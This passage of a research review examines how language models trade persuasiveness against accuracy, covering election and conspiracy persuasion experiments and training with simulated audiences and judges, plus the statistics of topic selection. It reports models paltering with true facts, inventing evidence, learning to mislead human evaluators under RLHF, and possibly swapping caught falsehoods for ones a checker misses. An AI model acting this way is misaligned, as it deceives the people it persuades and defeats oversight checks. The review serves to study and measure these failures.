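The British information prompt raised persuasion and lowered accuracy. Together with that finding, this result suggests that the direction of the trade-off depends on how many facts a model already uses. If both patterns hold generally, the best combinations of persuasion and accuracy occur at a moderate or high density of facts, and a very low density improves neither.

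Lin and colleagues also compared persuaders on opposite sides. In Poland, messages for Karol Nawrocki got accuracy ratings about 6 points lower than messages for Rafał Trzaskowski, yet each persuader moved people by 5.2 points. In an earlier experiment on the 2024 US election, messages for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on accuracy than messages for Kamala Harris. The share of people who intended to vote for the model's candidate rose by 1.4 percentage points after the Trump messages and by 2.1 after the Harris messages, with overlapping intervals. The researchers assigned the side at random, but changing the side changes the arguments and which voters are open to them, as well as the accuracy, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of false claims.

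The study's published persuasion prompts specify a "fact-based" approach, but none prohibits false claims. The only published prompt that does so is for a control group in a separate experiment on legalizing psychedelics, where the model argued that cats are better than dogs. The election results are therefore better evidence about ordinary persuasion prompts than about instructions to be truthful. Some coverage nonetheless presents the study as a test of such instructions. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who write that AI can spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

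### How true claims can mislead

When given the truth instruction, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, while the fact-checker rated only 5.9% of its claims false. Costello and colleagues think it did this partly by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model could argue that governments spray chemicals from aircraft by citing the facts that some aircraft trails last for hours and that governments have paid for cloud seeding, while omitting that the trails are made of ice.

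Suppose, for example, that eight true and independent facts bear on a theory. Three each double the odds that the theory is true, and five each halve them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all eight ends at 2³/2⁵, or 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Someone who starts at even odds but hears only the three favourable facts ends at 8 to 1, or 89%. Claim accuracy is 100% in both conversations. The second listener could protect herself by allowing for the missing facts, but only if she realized that the speaker was choosing which facts to mention.

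*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Claim accuracy measures only fabrication. Telling a model to stay truthful could therefore raise its accuracy score by shifting its deception from fabrication to omission and pragmatic distortion.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured this kind of shift without involving false claims. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, such as whether to invest in a financial product, and gave models three favourable and three adverse facts for each. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to invest. The researchers compared the two summaries on five measures, including which facts appeared,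 in what order and in what terms.

The models rarely left facts out. Even for the model with the largest shift in selection, the shift favoured the institution by less than a tenth of one fact. Order and wording changed more. For the model most affected, the chance that a favourable fact came before an adverse one rose by 17 percentage points. All 12 model configurations worded the facts more favourably to the institution, for instance by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Wording shifted by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 (every fact worded against the goal) to 1 (every fact worded in its favour).

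These results probably understate how selective a persuader can be. A summary of six supplied facts has room for all six, but a model in an open conversation can choose from everything it knows. Giannouris and colleagues also didn't test the summaries on human readers, so their results don't show how much the changes would persuade anyone.

Some fact-checkers partly account for slant. The one used by Lin and colleagues rated whole passages and took off points for one-sidedness. It rated a passage saying that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare as accurate, but gave it only 75 out of 100 because it left out his earlier openness to cuts. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's honesty, partly because it found the passage subjective and biased. A single score for both false claims and slant can't show which of the two an instruction reduced, so separate scores would be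 more useful.

### Right and wrong answers

Another way to catch misleading persuasion is to check whether people end up believing more true things. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did this with a quiz of ten two-option questions, paying participants for correct answers. Some participants worked alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

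In this experiment, accuracy means whether the answer the model argued for was correct. This differs from claim accuracy, since a model can defend a wrong answer with true statements or a right one with false statements. People answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer (a gain of 12.2 points), and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong answer (a loss of 15.1 points).

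In percentage points, Claude was slightly better at misleading people than at helping them, but it had less room to help. At most 29.8% of answers could change from wrong to right, and Claude achieved 41% of that change, compared with 22% of the possible change from right to wrong. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the figures were 34% and 23%. Truth had an advantage only when persuasion was measured as a share of the possible change, so whether truth persuades better or worse than falsehood depends on the scale used.

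The quiz also suggests that a truth instruction might weaken persuasion partly by making a model's tone less categorical, even if the facts stay the same. Claude was about 8 percentage points more persuasive than paid human persuaders, and Liu and colleagues attribute about 1.5 of those points to its greater use of words such as "completely" and "totally". They advise caution because such words may go along with other features of Claude's style.

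A quiz avoids the problem of paltering, because true claims that create a false impression would lower people's scores. This method doesn't carry over directly to political attitudes, because a question such as whether a country should cut its carbon emissions has no agreed correct answer. Researchers could instead ask participants factual questions, such as what a policy costs, before and after the conversation, and use the change in the number of correct answers as a second measure of accuracy.

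### Do people notice?

If Stafford is right that people will stop trusting inaccurate models, a model that argues for falsehoods would become less persuasive over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this prediction. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a model, one per conversation. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. The study then measured how much participants still relied on the model in the fifth.

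When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a perfect record 67% of the time and a model that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model with the perfect record had no advantage, persuading people 38% of the time compared with 48% for the model that had always been wrong.

Liu and colleagues found that people learned somewhat to resist Claude's wrong answers within a single quiz. With each additional question, the rate at which they followed wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while the rate for right answers showed no clear decline. General-knowledge questions may make wrong answers easier to spot, since people sometimes already know the answer. People have much less basis for judging 25 unfamiliar statistics about housing policy.

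The corrections at the end of the conspiracy studies support the same conclusion. After the standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a conversation correcting its false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. Some of this drop may be a demand effect, because participants first had to confirm that they understood they had probably heard false claims. Still, persuasion based on falsehoods seems easy to undo when a correction follows immediately. Measuring persuasion right after the persuasive conversation doesn't show how easily a correction can undo it.

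### Varying the demand for truth by degrees

The truth instruction gives only two points for GPT-4o, one with permission to invent evidence and one with a strict demand for accuracy, so it can't show how persuasion changes between them. Persuasion might fall very little with the first improvements in accuracy and much more with the last few, or it might fall steadily.

No published experiment appears to have varied in steps how strictly a model is told to stay truthful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closest, with models that were right 100%, 50% or 0% of the time. In its first experiment, which had feedback, the always-right model shifted people's confidence by 14.0 points more than the half-right model (p = 0.026), which shifted it by 11.4 points more than the always-wrong model (p = 0.17). The two differences look about equal, but there were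 only 123 participants, and the experiment varied the model's track record, not the claims it made within a conversation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied persuasion in steps instead, with prompts for neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to one of four prompts for the same model. The first would allow the model to invent claims, the second would not mention truth, the third would ask for accuracy, and the fourth would allow only claims that the model could support with a source. Because all four groups would be in the same study, age and timing couldn't explain the differences, and comparing the first two prompts would separate the effect of permitting invention from that of demanding truth. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of around 18 points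 for belief changes when GPT-4o argued for a theory. Detecting a 2-point difference between neighbouring prompts would then take about 1,300 people per prompt, or roughly 5,000 in total, for a single model arguing for one side.

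## Training experiments with simulated audiences and judges

Five thousand participants is already a lot for comparing four prompts, and training a model takes far more feedback. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches for 1,024 products. A language model played 20 customers choosing between two pitches for each product, which makes about 20,000 choices per training run. The experiments took about 75 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

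### What the substitutes measure

Replacing people with simulated audiences changes what the persuasion axis measures. In El and Zou's experiments, simulated customers choose between two messages, so the score is a win rate, where 50% is a tie. A message can win without changing anyone's mind, because it only has to beat the other message. Other researchers have a model play a juror who reports a probability of guilt after each argument. This comes closer to measuring attitude change, although the reported attitude is still a model's output. In a third design, a person or a model judges which of two answers to a question is right, and the researchers count how often a persuader wins and how often the judge is correct.

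These studies also measure accuracy differently. They test whether a message stays faithful to a source text or whether the judge ends up with the right answer, while the British experiments measured the accuracy of claims, so the results can't go on the same plot.

### Training models to win customers and voters

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling a product from its description, writing a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and writing a social media post from a news article. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, using 20 character sketches, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

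In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message. In the second, text feedback, the model also learns to predict each audience member's comments on the two messages.

The table gives win rates against the untrained model and the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections and social media). Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

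| Task and model | Win rate after training (%) | Flagged before training (%) | Flagged after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1, 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.4, 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3, 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4, 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.0, 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2, 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4, 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4, 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.0, 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8, 52.4 | 7.8 | 6.6, 5.5 |

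In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024, well within sampling error. The rises in election disinformation are each between 1 and 1.5 standard errors. The increase is clear for Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49, or four standard errors.

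Llama's posts and Qwen's sales pitches were exceptions to the pattern. After training, Llama's posts won slightly more often and fewer of them contained disinformation, so by these estimates the trained model dominates the untrained one. Qwen's sales pitches contained slightly more misrepresentation after training, but their win rate barely rose.

GPT-4o labeled a message "disinformation" if it introduced any number that wasn't in the source. One post counted because it gave 80 deaths when the article reported at least 78. A correct number from elsewhere would also count, but a false claim without a number would not. The misrepresentation check tested whether a pitch involved unfair or deceptive conduct. In a human review, it flagged 8 of 10 misleading pitches and none of 10 clean ones. A false-alarm rate of 2% would probably go unnoticed with only 10 clean pitches, but it would produce about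 as many flags as the check raised in the whole experiment.

The flagged messages are also too rare to explain most of the gains, unless the check missed many made-up claims. Text feedback added disinformation to about 3% of Qwen's posts. Even if each of those posts went from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the overall win rate would rise by only 1.6 points, and it rose by 7.5. This resembles the British results, where false claims looked more like a by-product of persuasion than its source.

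El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models again learned to win. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and election disinformation didn't change. Disinformation on social media rose by 9% instead of 71%. The side effects depend on the audience, even when the same model simulates every listener.

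### More persuasive debaters, better judges

An earlier experiment found that persuasiveness could help people reach the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. In a debate, two models that had read the story argued for different answers. In a consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. A tool marked each quotation from the story as genuine or not, and both formats had the same overall word limit.

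To make the models more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated best, much like reward-model selection in the British studies. Model judges reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when consultants were more persuasive. Human judges, who evaluated only the most persuasive models, were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

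For consultancy, some of this is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a judge accepts a right answer and q the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. Then

win rate = (p + q)/2 and judge accuracy = (p + 1 − q)/2.

For a win rate w of 50% or more, the highest possible accuracy is 1.5 − w, reached when p = 1. A consultant who wins 80% of the time leaves the judge right at most 70% of the time, and one who always wins leaves the judge right 50% of the time. This is a rare attainable frontier that can be calculated, and it exists because the consultant has to argue for wrong answers as often as right ones.

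A debate between two copies of the same model has no such limit, because one copy always wins and the win rate stays at 50%. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess. If g is the number of rating points by which a model argues better for right answers than for wrong ones, then

judge accuracy = 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)).

With g = 200, the judge is right 76% of the time. Making a model more persuasive helps the judge only if it raises g, as it did in these debates.

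### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result on the same collection of questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give replies that a reward model predicts people will rate highly. The trained model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 human evaluators with access to the full passage had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

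Training with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. That share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in a programming task that rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the question-answering model was better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping its story consistent.

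The best-supported explanation for why Khan and colleagues found the opposite is that their debaters faced an opponent. Their consultants had the same stories and quotation tool but no opponent, and greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. The reward also matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

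Wen and colleagues' evaluators had access to the text and the judges in the debates didn't, so access explains less than one might expect. Three minutes isn't long enough to check an argument against about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), so verified quotations may help more than the whole text. Khan and colleagues warn that without them a debater could make up a different story.

El and Zou's setup and the British experiments are both closer to consultancy than to debate. El and Zou's sellers had competitors, but neither seller could point out the other's errors, and the customers saw only the pitches. In the British experiments, people heard one persuader, with no opponent and no verified quotations.

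### A penalty for misleading

Researchers could trace a persuasion–accuracy frontier by training models with several different weights on persuasion and accuracy, then measuring both in each model. No one appears to have published such a frontier using claim accuracy. The closest work, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, compares two weights on a penalty for misleading or coercive tactics.

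The setting comes from Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, who turned trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into persuasion games. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one plays a sceptical juror who starts at a 10% probability of guilt. The larger model also audits the arguments for 11 forbidden tactics, such as inventing evidence or telling the juror what to believe. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting,

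reward = rise in the juror's probability of guilt − λ × (number of different forbidden tactics used).

With λ = 0, the average rise in probability increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. In a trial that took place before 1914, for example, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

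The set-up makes inventing evidence unusually effective. The juror can't see the evidence list and is told that whatever the prosecutor reveals is always true, so an invented letter is as useful as a real one. Human jurors would be more suspicious, so the sixfold rise shows what happens when nobody checks, and we can't learn much from it about how well invention works on people.

With λ = 0.3, each additional kind of forbidden tactic cancels a 0.3 rise in probability, so three cancel the largest possible rise. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model used 57% fewer kinds of tactic than at the start, and its persuasive effect had grown by 27%. A version first trained to imitate clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini used 72% fewer kinds, and its persuasive effect grew by 31%. Both versions' persuasive effects grew less than the unpenalized model's.

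The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be because it counts each kind of tactic only once per trial, so invented claims after the first don't increase it. A penalty on each false claim would track claim accuracy more closely. The models learned to recognize invented claims almost perfectly, but this training hardly reduced the number of forbidden tactics they used.

Training with many different weights could still miss part of a front. Take the five invented conditions from the start, and suppose training finds the one that maximizes persuasion + w × accuracy. At w = 0.5, V and X tie at 50, and W scores 48. X scores highest at any lower weight, and V at any higher one. Training therefore never selects W, even though W is on the observed front, because it lies below the straight line from V to X. To find conditions like W, researchers would have to set a minimum accuracy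 and maximize persuasion among the conditions that meet it.

### Do simulated audiences react like people?

The best evidence for simulated audiences comes from El and Zou, who showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The choices aren't independent, because they came from 38 people and 49 pairs. If answers about the same pair correlate at 0.1, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.6, and the trained model's share is still a little over two standard errors above 50%. But the result covers only one model and one task, which concerns purchases.

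Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that persuasion learned from a reward model can carry over to people, since the trained model misled human evaluators who had played no part in training the reward model.

Tests of single reactions are much less encouraging. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not, and asked eight models to play the poster. GPT-4o-mini, which had played El and Zou's customers, was right 54% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

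Whether one person changes their mind is partly luck, so even a perfect model of the average reader would often be wrong about individuals. This matters less for measuring a frontier, which requires only averages. It is more worrying that replies with new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The British information prompt calls for such material, so a simulated audience might rank it too low, even though it was the most persuasive British prompt.

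Models do somewhat better at picking the stronger of two arguments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge sided with the human majority in 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other in only 56%. However, the study measured which argument people found more persuasive, not whether either one changed their minds. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that a persuader got similar scores with simulated and human listeners, but a model assigned those scores.

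In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained persuaders against a listener simulated by a language model and had 45 people check 149 transcripts. The reviewers found the listener's changes of stance reasonable, but this doesn't establish that a person would have reacted the same way.

The sizes of simulated effects are unreliable. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulations with published human studies, which were not specifically about persuasion. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulations showed none or the opposite. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, and more of these were too large than too small. In an earlier study described in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026),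 unadjusted model outputs underestimated the effect of different headlines, recovering only 39% of it.

A simulated audience that undervalues new information distorts some conditions more than others, which can change which conditions are on the front. The same conditions would stay on the front if the simulation shrank every effect by the same factor. None of these tests ranked the same models and prompts by both simulated and measured attitude change, a comparison that would show how far to trust a simulated front.

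Adding more simulated people doesn't fix this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from a European survey and found that their answers varied along about five dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real respondents. If simulated listeners' errors about a message correlate at 0.3, averaging over 20 listeners reduces the error only as much as averaging over about three independent ones would (20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3), and a thousand listeners do hardly better. The plot's error bars would be tiny even though its points were in the wrong place.

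### When the audience and the fact-checker make the same mistakes

El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini as the audience and the closely related GPT-4o as the checker. The Old Bailey study used one model for both roles. Related models may make the same factual errors, so the checker could miss false claims that the audience accepts.

When the simulated audience and the judge believe the same falsehood, a persuader that asserts it scores higher on both persuasion and accuracy. Stating a true but obscure fact that they both doubt lowers both scores. Because shared mistakes move the two scores in the same direction, they tend to hide a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, and are a poor explanation for one that does appear.

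Training makes the problem worse because it steers the model toward false claims that the checker misses. Suppose a model makes 8 true and 2 false claims per conversation, and the checker passes all the true claims and a fifth of the false ones. Measured accuracy is 84%. Training with a penalty for claims the checker rejects could teach the model to replace the falsehoods that the checker catches with ones that it misses. Measured accuracy would rise to 100%, while true accuracy stayed at 80%. If the audience believed the new falsehoods too, persuasion wouldn't fall, and the measured frontier would move outward even though the model was no more accurate or persuasive.

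In the Old Bailey study, the same model can catch an invention as auditor that it believed as juror, because only the auditor sees the list of real evidence. The study also found similar results with a juror from another company, DeepSeek. People who reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials agreed with 95% of them, but they saw the verdicts first and may have deferred to them. Open political conversations have no complete list of true facts to check against, so the partial protection that the evidence list provides wouldn't carry over.

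Simulated audiences are still useful for deciding what to test on people. Researchers could train a dozen models, each with a different weight, use the simulation to choose five, and then measure those with survey participants and a fact-checker unrelated to the audience model. They would need about 4,700 participants in total to detect a difference of 2 percentage points between any two of the five.

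## How the choice of topics moves the points

Testing five trained models on 4,700 people reduces the effect of chance in who takes part, but not in which topics they discuss. A model may argue well about housing and badly about defence, so its place on the plot depends on how many of its conversations are about each.

### A point is an average over topics

Write P_j(c) and A_j(c) for the persuasion effect and claim accuracy of condition c on topic j, and w_j for the share of conversations about that topic. The plotted point is

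P(c) = Σ w_j · P_j(c) and A(c) = Σ w_j · A_j(c).

Suppose the information prompt raises persuasion by 3 percentage points on every topic, but lowers the share of accurate claims by 2 points on well-documented topics and by 20 on poorly documented ones. If a tenth of the topics are poorly documented, the average loss of accuracy is 3.8 points. If six tenths are, it is 12.8 points. Two careful studies could report these different losses and both be right about their own topics. If models run out of reliable facts, as AISI suggests, we would expect accuracy to fall more on poorly documented topics.

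Now suppose researchers draw T topics at random from a large population and use them in two conditions, with n participants in each. Let τ be the standard deviation, across topics, of the true difference in persuasion between the conditions. The variance of the estimated difference is

2s²/n + τ²/T.

Adding participants shrinks the first part, but only adding topics shrinks the second. The table uses an invented τ of 4 pp and about 2,650 people per condition, the sample size for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the third British experiment.

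| Topics | Error from topics alone (pp) | Standard error including participants (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 697 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With 10 topics, the choice of topics adds an error of about 1.3 pp, which recruiting more people wouldn't reduce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 pp, a study would need at least 126 topics even with unlimited participants. With 697 topics, it would need about 4,600 people per condition, compared with 3,800 if the choice of topics added no error. Spreading the same participants over more topics takes little extra work, since someone only has to write the additional statements.

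Some topics make every condition more persuasive. They move all the points together and leave the differences alone. If persuasion effects have a standard deviation of σ across topics in each condition, and the two conditions' effects correlate at ρ, then

τ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With σ = 6 and ρ = 0.8, τ is 3.8 pp. With ten topics, each point would be off by about 1.9 pp, usually in the same direction as the others. The same formulas apply to accuracy, with its own values of σ, ρ and τ.

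### How much effects vary between topics

In *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, Clifford and Rainey (2025) took a realistic estimate of how much effects vary across topics from an experiment on party cues. In such experiments, researchers tell people where the parties stand on a policy and measure how this changes their views. The effect varied across policies with a standard deviation of 0.18 on a seven-point scale, or 3 points on a 0–100 scale. A similar experiment by Ben Tappin, who also co-led the British persuasion experiments, gave the same figure.

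With that spread and 1,000 participants, a 95% confidence interval from one randomly chosen topic contains the average effect across topics only 72% of the time. With 3,000 participants the figure falls to 51%, because the interval narrows around the effect for that one topic. Researchers sometimes choose a topic because they expect a large effect. Clifford and Rainey calculate that if the topic's effect is a standard deviation above average, the interval from 1,000 participants contains the average effect 67% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too high. The test of GPT-5.6 used 60 issues on which earlier models had been especially persuasive, so the shift of 12.6 points probably overstates the model's average effect across the whole British list.

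How far a model moves people's beliefs also varies a good deal between conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues used software to sort their participants' theories into 18 topics, though about 47% of the descriptions fitted none of them. For each topic, they estimated the difference in belief change between conversations where a model argued for the theory and those where it argued against it. The difference was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military site. Each figure combines movement in two directions, so the average conversation moved people about half as far, or 19 and 9 points.

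These are the largest and smallest estimates, so two topics picked at random would usually differ by less. A range of 20 points among 10 to 18 topics suggests that the gap has a standard deviation of about 6 points across topics. The average of the two directions would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the same as for party cues. But participants chose their own theories, and people who choose 9/11 may be easier to persuade on any subject. The estimates adjust only for traits that the researchers measured, such as trust in AI.

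Both spreads come from comparing persuasion with either no persuasion or persuasion in the opposite direction. Two conditions that argue for the same position probably share much of this variation. With σ = 3 and ρ = 0.8, τ would be 1.9 pp, and ten topics would leave an error of 0.6 pp. The ranking of conditions depends on τ, but there appears to be no published estimate of it for two persuasion prompts or two models.

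Even the smaller value matters when a study uses very few topics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In its first study, the models argued on two American issues, against a $15 federal minimum wage and in favour of in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. With τ = 1.9, two topics leave an error of 1.3 pp in the difference between any two models, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models in the British experiments.

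### How the British researchers chose their issues

Hackenburg and colleagues took the ten issues for the first conversation from YouGov polls. Each covers a different policy area. Four of the positions lean towards Labour, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits, and four lean towards the Conservatives, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. The other two are neutral.

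The researchers built the longer list from two sources. The first was 611 issue topics on YouGov's website. GPT-4o removed those that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about a named person, which left 384. For the second, the researchers picked 15 policy areas, including healthcare, immigration and transport. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative positions on each, for a total of 360. The researchers then read all 744 entries and removed 47 that were unclear, irrelevant, inappropriate or awkwardly worded, which left 697.

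The list covers a wide range of national policy, but it isn't a random sample of any defined set of issues. Every position had the same chance of selection, so competition between utility companies counts as much as the funding of the health service, whereas a campaign would concentrate on a handful of issues. The filters removed local questions and questions about individual politicians, on which a model probably has the fewest reliable facts. Measured accuracy may therefore be higher than it would be for a chatbot arguing about a town's bypass or a candidate's voting record.

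The 697 positions also overlap. If the difference between two conditions varied between the 15 policy areas but hardly at all within them, the positions would provide little more information than 15 separate topics. With τ = 4, the error from topics would then be about 1.0 pp instead of 0.15 pp. The actual error is probably between these two values.

### What the published standard errors leave out

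The published methods describe standard errors that allow for unequal variation between participants, but they don't mention grouping participants by issue. These standard errors therefore include the 2s²/n term but leave out τ²/T. They are right for the issues in the study but too small for a claim about political issues in general.

The omission hardly matters for the long list, unless the positions overlap heavily. In the third experiment, a comparison between two of the larger groups has a standard error of 0.43 pp, which τ = 4 would raise to 0.45 pp.

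The choice of topics matters more for the first conversation, where 13 models argued about only ten issues. The largest Llama model was 7.5 pp more persuasive than the smallest Qwen model, a large enough gap to show that size helps at any plausible value of τ. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 2.4 pp more persuasive with its developer's post-training than with the researchers' own, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Adding topic variation reduces this to 2.7 standard errors if τ is 1.9 and to 1.7 if τ is 4, which leaves some doubt about whether the developer's post-training would also help on other issues.

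### How topics can create or hide a trade-off

The table shows two invented cases in which a new prompt replaces a plain one. Each cell gives the persuasion effect and the share of accurate claims.

| Topic | Case 1, plain prompt | Case 1, new prompt | Case 2, plain prompt | Case 2, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 4 pp, 70% | 6 pp, 64% | 12 pp, 70% | 14 pp, 76% |
| Housing | 8 pp, 80% | 10 pp, 74% | 8 pp, 80% | 10 pp, 86% |
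| Health | 12 pp, 90% | 14 pp, 84% | 4 pp, 90% | 6 pp, 96% |

In case 1, the new prompt raises persuasion by 2 pp and lowers accuracy by 6 points on every topic. Yet persuasion and accuracy correlate at +0.80 over the six combinations of topic and prompt, because the topics that are easy to argue persuasively are also easy to argue accurately. In case 2, the new prompt improves both on every topic, but the correlation is −0.80. Someone who plotted a point for each topic would misjudge the prompt's effect in both cases.

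Averaging over all three topics solves the problem. In case 1, the plain prompt scores 8 pp on persuasion and 80% on accuracy, and the new one scores 10 pp and 74%, which is the true trade-off. In case 2, the new prompt scores 10 pp and 86% and dominates the plain one.

The problem returns if studies test the two prompts on different topics. Suppose one study in case 1 tests the plain prompt on rail and housing, and another tests the new prompt on housing and health. The averages are 6 pp and 75% for the plain prompt and 12 pp and 79% for the new one, so the new prompt seems to improve both. In case 2, suppose the first study tests the plain prompt on housing and health, and the second tests the new prompt on rail and housing. The averages are 6 pp and 85% for the plain prompt and 12 pp and 81% for the new one, which looks like a trade-off, even though the new prompt is better on every topic.

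Random assignment prevents this within a study. In the British experiments, the software picked each participant's issue at random before it picked the condition, so every condition had the same mix of issues on average. The actual mixes still differed by chance. In the third experiment, a group assigned to one model with one prompt had about 330 participants, who would have covered only about 260 of the 697 issues. Two such groups would have had about 100 issues in common. The published standard errors include this chance variation, because differences between issues make the results vary more from one participant to the next.

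Adjusting for initial attitudes removes some of that noise from the persuasion estimates. Accuracy has no initial score to adjust for, so a condition that happens to get more of the poorly documented issues will look less accurate. Researchers could reduce this noise by including a term for each issue in the regression.

Nothing adjusts for differences in topics between studies. In the British team's experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.8 pp on the ten issues and 9.0 pp on the longer list, so the ten issues were fairly typical for that model's average persuasiveness. They might not be typical for accuracy or for the gap between two prompts. Using the same topics doesn't make two studies comparable. GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by 11 points between two experiments with the same 697 issues.

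### Accuracy by issue and by political side

The supplement to the British study breaks its results down by model, prompt, personalization and training, but has no section on individual issues. The third experiment had about 28 participants per issue, so a table of results for all 697 issues would be mostly noise. A statistical model that pools information across issues could still estimate how much the effects vary between them, and the 15 policy areas are large enough to compare directly. Comparing policy areas could test AISI's explanation for the trade-off, which implies that the information prompt reduces accuracy most where reliable facts are scarce.

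The side that a model argues for can also change its accuracy, as it did in the experiments on conspiracy theories and elections. In the election experiments, the accuracy of messages for Trump and messages for Harris differed by 22.5 points.

This could matter for the British list, where 49.4% of the positions lean towards Labour, 31.1% towards the Conservatives and 19.5% towards neither. Suppose claims for Conservative positions were 22.5 percentage points less accurate than claims for Labour ones, with neutral positions halfway between. Average accuracy would then be about 2 percentage points higher than on an evenly balanced list. If the gap between the sides were the same in every condition, every point on the plot would shift by the same amount and the observed front would keep its shape. A prompt that lowered accuracy mainly on one side would be a bigger problem, because the measured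 drop in accuracy would depend on the political balance of the list.

### Whether to treat topics as a random sample

The case for including τ²/T comes from psychology. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing a few dozen words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for the choice of participants but not the choice of words, so another set of words might have given a different answer. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, made the same point about experiments that use photographs of particular Black and white people to study reactions to the two groups. They noted that researchers seldom accounted for the choice of photographs, despite many warnings.

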